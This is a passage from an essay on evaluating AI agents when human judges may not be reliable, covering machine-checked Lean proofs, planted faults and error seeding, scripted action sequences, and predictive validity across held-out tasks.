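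*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with human experts on 30 scenarios from PHMForge, a benchmark for industrial maintenance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82, and the LLM judge agreed with them at 0.61. Patel and colleagues take this to mean that the model is a weaker rater than the experts it stands in for. That is the natural reading where the experts are reliable, but a judge better than the experts would also disagree with them whenever they were wrong. When the work is beyond the experts' ability, their agreement with a model can't show which of them is the better judge.

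### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical proofs can be checked without a human judge. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a theorem and its proof are written precisely enough for a small program to check that every step follows from earlier ones. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude, the company's model. Kelly and colleagues count the formalisation of the generalised version among the recent breakthroughs that make models' simple mistakes surprising.

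The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but Lean's community certified it the next day, as its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. These checks are short, and once they are done, the correctness of the result no longer depends on anyone's opinion of the argument.

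A benchmark developer who wants to credit the model with a particular ability needs to know more than whether the proof is correct. There was no earlier proof to copy, which rules out one of the most troublesome explanations for a high score. But Lean accepts a correct proof whether the model found the main idea or a mathematician supplied it, and whether it took one attempt or a thousand. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His account gives some idea of who did what, which Lean's check does not. Five days after the release there was also a 76,000-line version, which passed an outside mathematician's computer checks too. The two versions differ in length by a factor of more than 200, and presumably in how much anyone can learn from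 them, but they are equally correct.

The certified proof is enough to show that a person and a model together can settle a famous open problem. To determine what the model contributes, someone would have to vary the conditions, for example by withholding the guidance, recording the failed attempts and trying other open problems. A single success also doesn't provide a success rate. Most of the work agents do, from legal memos to customer service, has no formal statement that a program could check.

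### Planted answers

An evaluator can also hide an answer and see whether the agent finds it. Capture-the-flag exercises work this way, as do tests in which the agent looks for a fault that the evaluator put into a program. The evaluator doesn't have to be as able as the agent, because hiding something is often easier than finding it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product can be made as hard as the evaluator likes.

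Planted faults can even help to estimate how much an agent has missed when nobody knows the full list. Software testers call this error seeding. If an evaluator plants *k* faults and the agent finds *r* of them, along with *u* genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine faults is

*N* = *uk* / *r*

If the agent finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 genuine ones, the formula estimates that there are 40 genuine faults in total. It assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, so that the agent has found three quarters of each. If genuine faults are harder to find and the agent has found only half of them, there are 60. Checking the assumption would require knowing about the faults that everyone has missed, which error seeding was supposed to make unnecessary.

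Planted answers also narrow the task, which is one reason Cybench was a poor guide to results on the live university network. The agent can rely on there being something to find. If it finds a real weakness that nobody planted, it may get no credit unless a person can recognise it.

For longer tasks, the evaluator can specify a whole sequence of correct actions in advance. Patel and colleagues describe Gaia2, a benchmark in which a program compares the agent's actions with a sequence written by people. The program doesn't need a language model to grade the run. On 450 runs that people had labelled by hand, 99% of the runs it passed were labelled good, and it passed 95% of the runs labelled good. The method saves human effort but still relies on human knowledge, because people supplied both the correct sequences and the labels used to check the program's accuracy.

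### Predicting results on unseen tasks

Patel and colleagues propose judging a benchmark by its predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between systems' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. A benchmark could pass this test without any person doing the tasks.

They suggest three ways to choose the outside tasks. The easiest is to hold back a random sample, though they say only a failure would be very informative, because the held-back tasks are so similar to the rest. A harder test is to rank agents on, say, five kinds of industrial equipment and see whether the ranking holds for a sixth. The hardest is to change the wording but not the problem, by renaming a chiller, restating a date or adding irrelevant details.

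Rewording a problem can reveal errors even when nobody knows the answer. If an agent gives different answers to two versions of the same problem, at least one is wrong. This test misses errors when the agent gives the same wrong answer to both.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper with no new controlled experiments, and its main data come from a competition with 149 teams. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning, the two rankings of 20 entries correlated at 0.69. For carrying out tasks, the correlation among 13 entries was −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues treat the second figure as only suggestive, which seems right, because with an interval that wide the public ranking could still predict the hidden one fairly well.

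A high correlation can also hide a general drop in scores. The planning entries scored 11.3 points lower on average on the hidden tasks, although their ranking stayed largely the same. A company can use the ranking to choose between two agents, but it needs the absolute scores to decide whether to use an agent at all.

Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank systems by a new score, which is a system's average result minus penalties for uneven results and for a rank that varies across the outside tests. They haven't yet set the weights, which are supposed to make the score predict ranks on the outside tests. This introduces some circularity, because one of the penalties is already based on those ranks.

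The more basic limit is that two sets of tasks can share a fault. A program that does nothing would pass about 38% of the tasks in almost any random half of τ-bench's airline set, so its score on one half would closely predict its score on the other. If the same people wrote both answer keys with the same misconception, scores earned by matching their wrong answers would carry over just as reliably.

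The best outside test would be an outcome that doesn't depend on human judgment. The agents in Patel and colleagues' field advise on industrial machinery, so one could wait to see whether a pump that an agent has flagged breaks down. But this takes time, and it works only if the operator ignores the warning, because after a repair nobody can tell whether the pump would have failed.
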